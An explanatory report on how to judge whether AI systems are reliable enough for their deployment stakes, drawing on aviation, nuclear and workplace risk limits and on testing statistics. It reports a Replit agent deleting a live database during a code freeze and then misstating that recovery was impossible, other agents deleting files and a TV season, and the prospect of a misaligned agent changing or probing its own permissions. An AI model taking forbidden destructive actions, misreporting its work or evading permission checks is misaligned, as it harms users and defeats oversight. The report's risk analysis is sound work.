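# Indicators that AI is reliable enough for the stakes of its deployment

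## What it means for AI to be reliable enough for its use

A reliable system consistently does what it should under the conditions in which people really use it. AI systems now write software, answer customers and operate databases, and the companies that build and deploy them have to judge whether they are reliable enough for that work. Measurements such as test scores, accident counts and the results of deliberate attacks could inform this judgement, but each misses some kinds of failure. How reliable a system needs to be also depends on the work it does. An error rate that hardly matters when a tool drafts emails could ruin a company when the tool can delete the company's records.

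In July 2025 an AI agent, a system that uses tools to take actions over many steps, deleted a company's records. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application on Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs code from instructions in ordinary language. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent wiped a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies during a "code freeze", when nothing on the live system is supposed to change. The agent then produced a message wrongly stating that Lemkin could not restore the data. According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), the agent broke another freeze two days later, seconds after Lemkin had complained in public that he had no way to enforce one.

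Before relying on the agent, Lemkin needed to know how often it runs a destructive command that its user has forbidden, and how often the user can undo the result. Its success rate at writing code would not have warned him, since he had a prototype within hours and after a week was cheerfully expecting to spend $8,000 a month on the service. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, a Princeton study (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), matches the case to two measurements: how much harm an agent's errors do, and whether its behaviour holds up when testers reword the instructions. The study made that match after the event, and a test beforehand would have revealed the danger only if it had contained something like a live database and an order to leave it alone.

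### The terms

A *failure rate* is the number of failures divided by the number of opportunities to fail. The opportunities may be tasks, messages, miles or hours, and the choice greatly affects how high the rate looks. For example, an agent that breaks something once in 1,000 commands breaks something in roughly one out of ten working sessions if each session runs to 100 commands.

*Severity* is how much harm one failure does. *Exposure* is the amount of use in which a failure could occur, and it is the denominator of the failure rate. The *stakes* of a deployment are the harm that failures could do, which depends on severity, exposure and how easily people can undo errors.

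*Reliability* covers both how consistently a system does what it should under the conditions of its use and how limited the harm is when it fails. Rabanser and colleagues show why both matter with two imaginary file-management agents. Each completes 80% of its tasks, so their success rates don't reflect the difference in harm when they fail. One sometimes misnames a folder, which takes someone a few seconds to fix. The other has twice permanently deleted documents from a shared drive.

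Reliability differs from *capability*, which is the difficulty of the work a system can manage. A very capable system can be more erratic than a modest one working within its limits. According to the Princeton study, the distinction would be redundant for a system that never failed, but current systems are far from perfect on realistic work. Two agents with the same success rate can still differ in a way that matters to their users, because one fails on a fixed set of tasks that people can learn to avoid and the other fails on different tasks each time.

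Reliability also differs from *alignment*, which concerns whether a system pursues the aims its developers and users intend. Rabanser and colleagues warn that an agent could behave consistently, tolerate faults and report its confidence accurately while working towards the wrong goal. Their measurements also leave out deliberate attacks. A deployment can therefore go wrong through ordinary malfunction, misuse (a person gets past the safeguards and obtains harmful help) or misaligned behaviour, and good results on one provide little information about the other two. The cause of a failure is not always easy to identify. The Replit deletion looks like malfunction. The agent afterwards produced an apology and a reference to panic, but this is weak evidence of why it issued the command, because a model can generate such text whatever the cause.

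### Expected harm

A simple relation ties the terms together:

**expected harm = exposure × failure rate × average severity**

Suppose a company's agents attempt one million tasks in a year, fail on 3 in every 1,000 and do $100 of damage per failure. The expected harm is 1,000,000 × 0.003 × $100, or $300,000. Over the next year, the developer cuts the failure rate to 1 in 1,000, but use grows by a factor of 4.6. The agents now attempt 4.6 million tasks, fail on 4,600 of them and do $460,000 of damage. Harm has risen by about half (4.6 ÷ 3 ≈ 1.53) even though each task is less likely to fail. To keep harm level, the developer would have had to cut failures to about 0.65 per 1,000.

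The failure rates and dollar amounts are invented, but the growth figure is an actual estimate. In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to run AI agents was growing 4.6-fold a year, compared with 2.6-fold for raw computing power. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li derives the number from chip sales and an index of how well each chip runs AI models. Li (2026) explains in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* that the index accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic speed.

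Capacity is only a proxy for use, because chips can stand idle and one task can consume far more computing than another. Other proxies give very different answers. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) found that the number of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) was growing around tenfold a year, both at Google and across all providers, though it called its estimates of demand highly uncertain. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that near-daily use of AI has "more than doubled". In the example, harm would have more than tripled if use had grown tenfold, but fallen by a third if use had only doubled. Token counts overstate growth in tasks if each task takes more tokens than before, and counts of frequent users leave out how much more work each user hands over. Exposure can grow even faster within a single organisation. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports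 that spending on coding agents by OpenAI's own researchers was recently doubling about every month.

"Adequate progress" in reliability therefore depends on two trends, the fall in harm per task and the growth in use. A score that tracks only the first cannot show whether people are getting safer overall. As agents improve, users also give them more consequential work, so the average failure may do more harm even as failures become rarer. If average severity doubled in the worked example, harm would triple.

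An average can also hide a rare, expensive failure. If 9,999 of 10,000 failures cost $1 each and one costs $990,001, the average is exactly $100, as in the example, but a tester who examined a few hundred failures would almost certainly miss the expensive one and estimate severity at $1. Rabanser and colleagues use a version of the same relation, multiplying the probability of a violation by its expected severity. They exclude the result from their overall reliability score because averaging it with other qualities would hide rare disasters. For high-stakes work, expected harm is best read alongside a separate estimate of the worst plausible failure.

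### Who checks the output, and who can undo it

The same error rate can be tolerable in one setting and unacceptable in another, often depending on whether a person checks the output before it takes effect. A programmer who reads each suggestion from a coding assistant discards the bad ones. *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan's summary of the Princeton study for general readers, gives such tools a reliability "discount" because someone reviews their output, but gives none to unattended agents.

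A user who checks an assistant's work can greatly reduce the number of errors that get through. If an assistant gets 10% of 1,000 daily tasks wrong and its user catches 95% of the errors, five a day get through. Without the user, all 100 do. For high-stakes autonomous work, Rabanser and colleagues think success rates would have to reach 99.9% to 99.999% before unpredictable failures stopped mattering. At 1,000 tasks a day, that means between one failure a day and one every hundred days. They offer this range as their view and do not derive it, and a harm calculation for a particular use could well give a stricter or looser one.

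Human review justifies a lower reliability standard only if the reviewer sees each action before it happens, can recognise an error, and does not depend on the agent for the facts. Speed alone can make the first condition impossible to meet. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* describes a coding agent that allegedly removed more than 460 files a second, too fast for anyone to review. Lemkin's case also fails the last condition, because he initially took the agent's word that recovery was impossible. He later told Fortune that he should have challenged it. Coding tools are the standard example of AI that assists a person, but the Replit agent could act directly on a live database, so for that purpose it was automation.

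Reversibility matters for a similar reason, since it determines how much harm remains once somebody notices a failure. A failure rate does not measure this, because it counts a deletion as one failure whether or not the data can be recovered. Lemkin got his data back using Replit's rollback function. The technology news site The Stack pointed out that Replit's own quick-start guide had said the function also reverts database changes. The makers of a Swedish reality competition show appear to have been less lucky. *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, 2026) reports that an agent deleted the entire final cut of their upcoming season. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* adds that the agent had access to the production server and that months of work were lost.

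Replit's response shows how much an operator can reduce risk without improving the model. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced an automatic separation between development and live databases, a better rollback system, and a mode in which the agent plans but does not change the code. The separation and the rollback lower the severity of a bad command, and the planning mode lowers exposure, though none of the three makes the agent less likely to issue a bad command. A reliability figure for the model alone would not reflect these changes, which is a reason to measure the whole deployed system where possible.

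### From a number to a decision

People often confuse three things when they argue about whether an AI system is "safe enough": an indicator, a threshold and a decision. An *indicator* is a quantity tracked over time as evidence about reliability, such as an agent's rate of forbidden deletions, which might be two per 10,000 sessions. A *risk threshold* is a stated limit on the likelihood and severity of harm, such as one forbidden deletion per 100,000 sessions. Above that limit, nobody should use the system without further protection. The *decision* is what someone then does, such as keeping the agent away from live databases until the rate falls.

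Evidence can establish an indicator's value, within some margin of error, but it cannot set the threshold, which depends on how much harm people are willing to accept and for what benefit. Aviation's target of no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, for example, was a choice. A deployment decision also depends on what the alternative to the AI system would be and whether the indicator measures the right failure. Meeting a reliability threshold is therefore best treated as necessary but not sufficient. Rabanser and colleagues make the same point about their own metrics, which they fear could be used to justify premature deployment.

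Indicators also differ in timing. A *leading* indicator can reveal a problem before harm occurs, while a *lagging* one counts harm afterwards. For an airline's AI customer-service agent, the number of skipped identity checks is a leading indicator and the number of hijacked accounts is a lagging one. If the agent skips a check because the caller gave a booking number, and the caller is the real customer, nobody is harmed. But a stranger who guessed a booking number could exploit the same shortcut.

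Leading indicators arrive early enough to be useful, but relying on them means assuming that behaviour in tests, or a minor breach in use, predicts serious harm later. Lagging indicators don't require that assumption, but they arrive only after harm has occurred. They can also be hard to interpret. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* entry records the Replit deletion under 18 July 2025, but one recorded event doesn't give a rate unless we also know how many sessions passed without one. Surveys can supply the missing denominator. Epoch AI reports that polls it ran with Ipsos in June and September 2026 found no detectable rise in the share of US adults who had experienced a cyber incident, even as AI models became more capable at hacking. That is decent evidence against a broad wave of misuse over that summer, but the polls would not reveal a rare attack on a power grid or one that somebody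 was still preparing.

The table sets out the main candidates by when they give their signal and which failures they can detect.

| Indicator | Timing | Failures it can detect |
|---|---|---|
| Success over repeated runs of the same task | Leading | Malfunction |
| Length of task a system completes at a fixed success rate | Leading | Malfunction, on the kinds of task in the test |
| Failure rate estimated before release | Leading | Any kind that the testers know to look for |
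| Findings of red teams, who deliberately try to make a system fail | Leading | Mostly misuse, some misaligned behaviour |
| Audits that search a model for hidden flaws | Leading | Mostly misaligned behaviour |
| Developers' own criteria for release | Leading | Mostly severe misuse and misaligned behaviour |
| Incident counts and incident rates | Lagging | Any kind that someone notices and reports |

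## How much risk other industries accept

Regulators of aircraft, nuclear reactors and factories have set numerical limits on acceptable risk for decades, and proposals for AI often start from those limits. They range from one in 1,000 to one in a billion, but are hard to compare because each applies to a different event and unit of exposure (a worker's death per year, damage to a reactor core per reactor-year, the loss of an aircraft per flight hour).

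### Aircraft and reactors

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires failures in an aircraft's systems to be rarer the worse their results would be. Under the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a failure that could injure passengers may happen no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours, and one that could kill a small number of people no more than about once in 10 million. A catastrophic failure, which would kill several people and usually destroy the aircraft, may happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours.

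One in a billion is the limit for a single *failure condition*, such as the loss of all hydraulic power. It is not a limit on crashes, which pilots' mistakes and bad weather also cause, and the FAA states that its values are not accident-rate goals. British regulators derived the figure from their work on Concorde in the 1960s. They started from a severe accident rate of about one per million flight hours and estimated that the design of aircraft systems accounted for 10% of it, which left one per 10 million hours for all systems together. Adding up every hazard would have been impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

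**1 in 10 million ÷ 100 = 1 in 1 billion per flight hour**

The result depends heavily on the assumption that an aircraft has 100 such conditions. An aircraft with 1,000, each exactly at the limit, would have an average of one catastrophe every million hours from its systems alone, which is as high as the rate for all severe accidents that the regulators started with.

The FAA generally does not allow any single failure to cause a catastrophe, however improbable that failure seems. Engineers therefore usually reach one in a billion by designing aircraft so that a catastrophe takes at least two failures. If a backup has a hidden fault one-thousandth of the time, and the main system fails once in a million hours, the two coincide about once in a billion hours. This multiplication works only if the failures are independent, so the FAA treats any set of failures as one failure unless the manufacturer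 can show that they are independent.

A regulator can also set one overall limit and let the operator decide how to divide it among hazards. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of US rocket launches. Explosive debris, toxic release and blast used to have separate limits of 30 in a million each. A single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, slightly more than the old total of 90, then replaced them. An operator can now accept more risk from blast if it cuts the risk from debris.

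Nuclear regulators in the United States began without a number for acceptable risk. In the 1950s nobody could estimate the probability of a reactor accident, so regulators made pessimistic assumptions about accidents and required several layers of protection. A method for estimating the risk of common reactor types became available only in 1975, according to *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

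In 1980 an advisory committee proposed a goal of no more than one large-scale fuel melt per 10,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). The committee thought sabotage, earthquakes and multiple failures would make a much lower figure too hard to demonstrate. It therefore proposed a separate limit on the chance that a melt would release a large amount of radiation, so reactor owners would have to work on containing accidents as well as preventing them.

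NRC staff (1997) later used the same 1 in 10,000 for the yearly chance of damage to a reactor's core, as a working substitute for the agency's public health goals. At that rate, 100 reactors would average one damaged core a century. The NRC originally meant its safety goals to guide general rules, not to decide whether a particular plant should get a licence.

### Protective equipment and workplaces

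IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic systems that prevent accidents, such as one that closes a valve when the pressure in a tank gets too high. It defines four *safety integrity levels*, each with a range of permitted failure rates. The rate is measured as the chance of failing when needed for equipment that seldom has to act, and as dangerous failures per hour for equipment in frequent or constant use.

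| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

A figure for level 4 means little without its scale. A rate of 1 in 50,000 per demand meets level 4, but the same rate per hour misses even level 1. Designers can choose the level by working backwards from the harm. Suppose a tank would burst once in 10 years without the valve, and the designers will accept one burst in 50,000 years. The valve may then fail at most once in 5,000 demands, which calls for level 3.

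The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) sets its limits for people instead of equipment. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* puts the highest tolerable risk of death at 1 in 1,000 a year for workers and 1 in 10,000 a year for members of the public, who have the risk imposed on them. Risks below about 1 in a million a year are "broadly acceptable". A risk between that level and the upper limit is tolerable only if the company keeps it "as low as reasonably practicable", which means reducing it until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

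HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which the regulator has since withdrawn, expressed this test in money. It valued preventing one death at about £1.65 million in 2008 and mentioned a suggested multiplier of up to 10 for the highest tolerable risks. On those figures, a measure that would prevent 0.2 deaths over its lifetime is worth £330,000, and a company whose risks are close to the tolerable limit might have to spend £3.3 million on it.

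Risks rarely reach the upper limits, according to HSE. Even in construction, a worker's risk of death in 1999/2000 was about 1 in 21,000. Public concern often forces action well before a risk reaches the limit. Domestic gas, for example, killed about 1 person in 1.5 million a year, which is below the broadly acceptable line. HSE still took enforcement action, because some landlords skipped safety checks and put their tenants at much greater risk than the average. HSE also has a separate limit for disasters. It considers the risk from a major industrial site intolerable if the chance of an accident that kills 50 or more people is above 1 in 5,000 a year.

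Koessler and colleagues note complaints that the middle band's standard, "as low as reasonably practicable", is vague, encourages excessive caution and holds back innovation. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has proposed dropping a similar rule for radiation, according to the Washington Examiner's *Nuclear regulators remove requirement to keep radiation ‘as low as is reasonably achievable’*. The commission's chair, Ho Nieh, denies that this lowers the standard for safety.

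### Converting a limit for AI

To turn a limit on harm into a failure rate for AI, someone has to choose the amount of harm and estimate the exposure. Suppose that a company's agents take a billion actions a year and that its regulator will accept at most ten severe harms a year:

**10 ÷ 1,000,000,000 = 1 in 100 million per action**

At 1,000 actions an hour, an agent that does severe harm once in 100 million actions would do so once in 100,000 hours. That is 10,000 times as often as the FAA permits any one catastrophic failure condition. The limit also has to tighten as use grows. If the number of actions rose 4.6-fold, keeping the total at ten severe harms would require a rate of 1 in 460 million.

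Ten is also only an average, so if harms occur independently, a system that runs at exactly 1 in 100 million will cause more than ten severe harms in about four years out of ten. To be 95% sure of staying within ten in a given year, the company would need an average of about six severe harms a year, or roughly 1 in 160 million actions. Showing that a system meets any of these rates takes a great deal of testing.

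A human check relaxes the requirement on the AI. If a reviewer catches 90% of severe errors before they take effect, the AI can make one severe error in every 10 million actions. But a reviewer who catches 90% of all errors may not catch 90% of the severe ones. Often the rate for severe errors will be different, because a long and confusing task can mislead both the AI and the reviewer. If the reviewer catches only half of the severe errors, the AI can make at most one in 50 million actions. A company that relied on the 90% figure would average 50 severe harms a year instead of the ten it planned for.

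Aviation avoids figures like 90%. The FAA does not consider it feasible to put probabilities on crew errors. Instead, the manufacturer has to show that the crew will recognise a warning and can act on it in time without an excessive workload. It may then assume that the crew will do so. A company that wants to count human review of AI as a numerical reduction in risk would have to measure what share of severe errors reviewers catch under their normal workload.

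### An absolute limit or a human baseline

Ten severe harms a year was an arbitrary choice. Another approach is to require the AI to do better than the person it replaces. The nuclear committee did something similar in 1980, using coal as its baseline. It estimated that pollution from coal killed between 10 and 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity. For the same output of nuclear power, it proposed a ceiling of 10 delayed cancer deaths, equal to the lowest estimate for coal, and a goal of fewer than two.

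The main argument for a human baseline is that an absolute limit can lead to more deaths by delaying a useful system. Suppose dosing errors by hospital staff kill 100 patients a year across a health service. An AI system available today would reduce that to 70, but the regulator allows no more than 10, which will take another five years to achieve. Waiting would mean 30 more deaths a year, or 150 in total, and more still if the system would have improved in use.

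The calculation relies on the estimate of 70. If the tests were too easy and the true figure is 130, early adoption kills 30 extra patients a year until somebody notices. A limited trial is usually the sensible response, because it exposes few patients while showing whether the estimate was right. It is less helpful when the feared failure is rare and enormous, because the trial will probably end before the failure occurs.

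An absolute limit can also address problems that a human baseline misses. The baseline compares rates, so total harm can still rise if a cheap AI system takes on far more work than the person did. An average can also hide unfairness, as it did with gas safety. For example, a medical system could beat doctors overall while doing worse for children. Some tasks have no human baseline because nobody has done them at the speed or scale of an AI system.

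For misuse, the natural baseline is what criminals could do without the model. Koessler and colleagues recommend limiting the absolute increase in risk, because a 5% rise in fatal heart attacks would kill far more people than a 5% rise in fatal shark attacks. They also warn that if each company counts its competitors' models as part of the baseline, each can excuse its own recklessness by pointing to the others.

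A regulator could adapt HSE's framework to combine the two standards. The framework sets a limit on risk that no benefit can normally override, and weighs costs against benefits below that limit. For AI, the regulator could require a system to beat the human baseline for each affected group and also cap the total number of severe harms. The cap would matter most for disasters that a single human worker could not cause.

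### Proposals for AI risk thresholds

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to define the point at which severe risks from their models would be intolerable. Companies have mostly defined this point by what a model can do rather than by estimates of risk. Koessler and colleagues argue that companies should set limits on risk first. For example, a limit might be that a model must not raise the yearly chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack by more than 0.1 percentage points (these numbers are invented).

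Koessler and colleagues think this kind of limit has several advantages. It applies directly to the harm society cares about, whereas a model's abilities are only a proxy for that harm. A company can compare the risks from cyberattacks and biological weapons in the same units and divide its safety budget accordingly. Setting the limit in advance also makes it harder for the company to decide later that whatever risk remains is acceptable. A regulator can also fix the outcome and let developers find the cheapest way to achieve it. US reactor licensing has moved in this direction. According to the American Action Forum's *New NRC Nuclear Reactor Licensing Rule*, designers may now propose safety objectives and show how their reactors meet them, whereas older rules prescribed the methods.

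Koessler and colleagues do not want such limits alone to decide releases, because estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable. They recommend that a company first choose an acceptable level of risk, then map the steps by which a model's abilities could lead to harm. The company can then work out which abilities would push the risk over the limit, and require stronger safeguards for any model that has them. This is more practical than estimating risk before every release, but it still depends on guesses about how many people would attempt an attack and how far they would get without the model.

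In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, a paper led by SaferAI, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) describe a larger role for regulators. Developers would model how an AI system's abilities could lead to real harm, independent experts would audit these risk models, and regulators would compare the results with limits set beforehand. The paper's review found that nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines all combine probabilities with fixed requirements, such as aviation's rule against single failures. Touzet and colleagues would like AI to have equivalent requirements, but developers can guarantee little about a model because they fit it to data instead of designing its parts. Touzet and colleagues therefore call for research into AI systems whose safety can be proved.

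Both papers leave regulators and policymakers to set the actual number for acceptable risk. Existing practice offers them little guidance, because standards differ widely between industries and countries. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable frequency of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion a year, a factor of 100,000. HSE's approach grew out of a public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. HSE recounts that Sir Frank Layfield, who led the inquiry, concluded in 1986 that public opinion should underlie the evaluation of risk.

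A numerical limit also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates, or that companies split a scenario into steps and ask different assessors to judge each one. An assessor who sees only one step, such as acquiring a pathogen, would find it harder to steer the final estimate.

### Objections to borrowing these limits

At the AI Action Summit in 2025, experts from the nuclear and aviation industries joined AI developers and researchers to discuss how AI compares with those industries. The OECD's summary, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, covers the comparison under the heading "Beware the analogy". Some participants pointed out that advanced AI is new, keeps changing, has little accident data and can be used for almost anything. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss thresholds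 for it. The history partly supports them. F.R. Farmer, of the UK Atomic Energy Authority, suggested a numerical criterion for reactors in 1967, eight years before the American method for estimating reactor risk appeared. People can therefore set a limit before they have good risk estimates, but they can't enforce it properly without them.

A more specific objection is that nobody can list an AI system's failures in advance. Aircraft engineers work out what would happen if each function failed and calculate how likely each failure is. No such list could cover everything an agent with a web browser and a company's passwords might do wrong.

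The best reply is to list harms instead of causes. The FAA accepts this for complicated equipment. Software that predicts windshear (sudden changes in wind) may be complex, but its failures can be listed as false alerts, misleading information and loss of the ability to predict. An agent that can only issue refunds of up to $50 also has few ways to do serious damage, whatever goes wrong inside it. This works well for narrow deployments but poorly for a general-purpose model that millions of people use as they like.

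Risk limits from other industries suit AI malfunctions better than misuse, because attackers look for the weakest point in a safeguard and share what they find. A model might refuse a dangerous request 99,999 times out of 100,000 until somebody publishes a trick that works almost every time. The FAA leaves sabotage out of the external events in its aircraft safety analysis. Analysts can still estimate how many people will attack an AI system and how often they will succeed, but such an estimate can go out of date overnight, so it needs frequent revision and should not be the only protection.

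Copies of one model can also fail together. Two independent checkers that each miss one error in 1,000 will both miss about one in a million, but two copies of a model with the same blind spot may both miss one in 1,000. Under the FAA's rule on independence, the copies would count as a single check. Shared flaws also make failures happen close together, so a year's worth of harm might occur in one afternoon. Companies can reduce the problem by using different kinds of checks and releasing updates gradually. Regulators can set a separate limit for large events, as HSE does for accidents that kill 50 people.

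The most serious objection is that aviation does not apply its probability target directly to software. The FAA uses such probabilities only for hazards that can be controlled statistically, such as worn-out parts. Complex software can have too many possible states to test them all, so manufacturers rely on *development assurance*. They write down what the software must do, check that those requirements are complete and correct, and verify that the design meets them, with more rigour where failure would be worse. An AI developer cannot simply copy this process, because nobody wrote the rules that a trained model follows or can trace each part of the model back to a requirement.

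AI developers do have an advantage, since their systems perform so many tasks that moderate failure rates can be measured directly. They can also put ordinary software around the model and apply aviation's methods to that software. Suppose an agent attempts a forbidden deletion in 1 of every 10,000 sessions, and a separate permission system fails to block 1 in 10,000 attempts. A deletion then gets through in about 1 of every 100 million sessions, although neither part is nearly that reliable alone. The permission system serves a similar purpose to the pressure valve, and its designers can write requirements for it and test it against them. As with the aircraft's backup, multiplying the two rates is valid only if the failures are independent. They would not be independent if the agent could change its own permissions or searched for gaps in them, as a misaligned agent might.

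## How much evidence a low failure rate needs

A system that completes a test without failing may still fail in use. For example, a system that fails once in 1,000 tasks on average has about a 90% chance of completing 100 tasks without failing. To show that a system's failure rate is below a given limit, a test has to be long enough that a system failing at that limit would probably fail at least once.

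### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails on each task with probability p, and that its failures are independent, meaning that one failure makes another neither more nor less likely. The chance that it completes n tasks without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers usually want a system at the limit to have no more than a 5% chance of passing, which gives the number of tasks they need:

**(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 ÷ p**

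If a system completes n tasks without failing, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, a result known as the *rule of three*. A run of 30,000 tasks without a failure therefore supports a claim of at most one failure in 10,000. The rule comes from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for the failure rate p, using the fact that ln 0.05 is about −3 and, when p is small, ln(1 − p) is about −p.

The 95% means that a system whose failure rate was above the bound would have at least a 95% chance of failing during the test. The chance that this particular system is within the bound may be different, because it also depends on how plausible a low failure rate was beforehand. A system that completes the test without failing could still do a good deal of harm, since one exactly at the bound would average three failures over the next n tasks.

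The test has to be longer if the system is allowed to fail once or twice and still pass.

| Failure rate to demonstrate | Tasks needed with no failures | With one failure | With two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 | 63,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 4.7 million | 6.3 million |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 4.7 billion | 6.3 billion |

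Before they start, testers have to decide how many failures to allow. If they plan 299 tasks but extend the test to 473 when they see one failure, a system that fails once in 100 tasks will pass about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. Allowing no failures keeps the test short, but it rejects many good systems. If the limit is one failure in 100 tasks, a system that fails once in 200 still has a 78% chance of failing at least once in 299 tasks.

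Accepting less confidence also shortens the test. *CORE-RL* (2026), which evaluates AI systems trained by trial and error, uses 90% confidence and a maximum failure rate of one in 20. That takes 45 runs without a failure, compared with 59 at 95% confidence. If the system fails three times, reaching 90% confidence takes 132 runs in total.

### Clean results on AI tests

Safety tests for language models are often too small to support claims about rare failures. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the rule of three to AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 adversarial prompts. A model that gives no harmful answers on AdvBench could still give one for every 174 such prompts. If its true rate were one in 1,000, it would have a 59% chance of giving no harmful answers on the test.

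Seven of the eight test suites in Kaur's study are large enough to rule out a failure rate of one in 100. None can rule out a rate of one in 1,000, which takes about 3,000 prompts, and Kaur thinks developers will need other kinds of evidence for the rarest harms. Comparing two models' failure rates takes more prompts than putting an upper limit on one model's rate. A tester needs about 3,700 prompts for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in harmful answers from one in 100 to one in 200.

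Developers can also misjudge how much a small test shows if they calculate error bars in the usual way, which assumes that the average score follows a bell curve. If a model never fails in 100 trials, this method gives an error bar of zero width, whereas the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that such error bars are usually far too narrow on tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. The paper recommends alternatives and provides free software to calculate them.

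### Why testing alone cannot reach the strictest limits

Researchers faced this problem decades ago, when computers began to control aircraft and reactors. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system fails on average once in 10 billion hours, or about 1.1 million years. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would still wait an average of 114 years for the first failure. The calculation assumes a constant failure rate and tests that run at normal speed.

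Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also considered whether testers could save time by extrapolating from how much rarer failures become with each bug fix. For one program, the trend implied that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that the last of them would take about 340,000 years to appear.

They found an exception that could help with AI. If a system receives only one input a day in use and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, they can reach the same target in about 1.3 years. AI developers can also run many copies in parallel. If the limit is one severe harm in 100 million actions, the rule of three requires 300 million actions without one. One agent taking 1,000 actions an hour would need 34 years to complete them, but 1,000 copies would need less than two weeks. Checking the results is then likely to be the bottleneck, because somebody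 has to recognise any severe harm among 300 million actions.

Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what an observer should believe after a clean test. They assumed a constant failure rate and an observer with no earlier opinion about it. After t₀ clean hours:

**chance of no failure in the next t hours = t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)**

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the system therefore has only an even chance of lasting another 1,000. For an even chance of lasting a billion hours, it would first need to run for a billion hours without a failure. An observer who already believes strongly that the system is reliable can manage with less testing, but then the conclusion rests mostly on that belief. To conclude after 1,000 hours of testing that the system has an even chance of lasting a million, the observer must have been nearly convinced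 before the test that it would last that long.

A developer's good track record is only limited evidence that its next product will be reliable enough. On Littlewood and Strigini's assumptions, if a developer's last n products all met their reliability targets, the chance that the next one will too is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes that chance is 11/12, which leaves an 8% chance of missing the target, far too high if the target is meant to prevent a disaster.

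In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) found that their basic message still held after 20 years. Faster computers had made very large simulated tests practical, but the main doubt was then whether the simulation and the method of judging its results were correct. Littlewood and Strigini also denied having set a universal limit on what testing can show, since the limit depends on the system and the available evidence.

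In 2013, the United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven. In the RAND study *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock calculated that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far.

That is the most favourable case, because it assumes that the cars never kill anyone during the test. If their death rate were really 20% lower than that of human drivers, the same fleet would have to drive about 11 billion miles, over 500 years, to have an 80% chance of proving it. Kalra and Paddock treat every mile as equally risky and the human death rate as known and fixed, but human driving changes too, which makes the comparison harder. Their figures are for test driving before release, and companies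 can collect miles much faster once the public uses the cars.

### What breaks the calculation for AI

The rule of three's bound applies to real use only if the test tasks resemble a random sample of what users will ask. Zhao (2026) argues in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* that the same model can therefore be reliable for one user and unreliable for another. Suppose a model fails on one in 1,000 routine requests and one in 20 unusual ones. It will fail about 1.5 times per 1,000 requests for a user who makes 1% unusual requests, and nearly 16 times for a user who makes 30%.

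Public safety tests differ from ordinary use. Kaur compared two of them with 9,089 real requests and found that test prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the real requests. The difference is partly deliberate because the tests imitate attackers, and the comparison does not show how closely they match real attacks. But unless there is reason to think that test prompts resemble real requests, a test with no failures puts no limit on the failure rate in use. Testers who know how often each kind of request occurs can still test the hard kinds more heavily, then weight the results to match real use.

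A long list of bugs found and fixed in testing is also weak evidence of reliability, because many of those bugs may rarely cause failures. Zhao describes a study of large IBM products in which about a third of the faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of use. Removing 100 such faults prevents one failure every 50 years, whereas removing one that causes a failure every five years prevents ten times as many. This reasoning applies to malfunction but not to misuse, because attackers look for rare flaws.

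Testers can also overlook failures. If the person or AI model grading the answers misses half of the failures, a run of 30,000 tasks with no recorded failures supports an upper limit on the failure rate of only one in 5,000.

#### Failures that cluster

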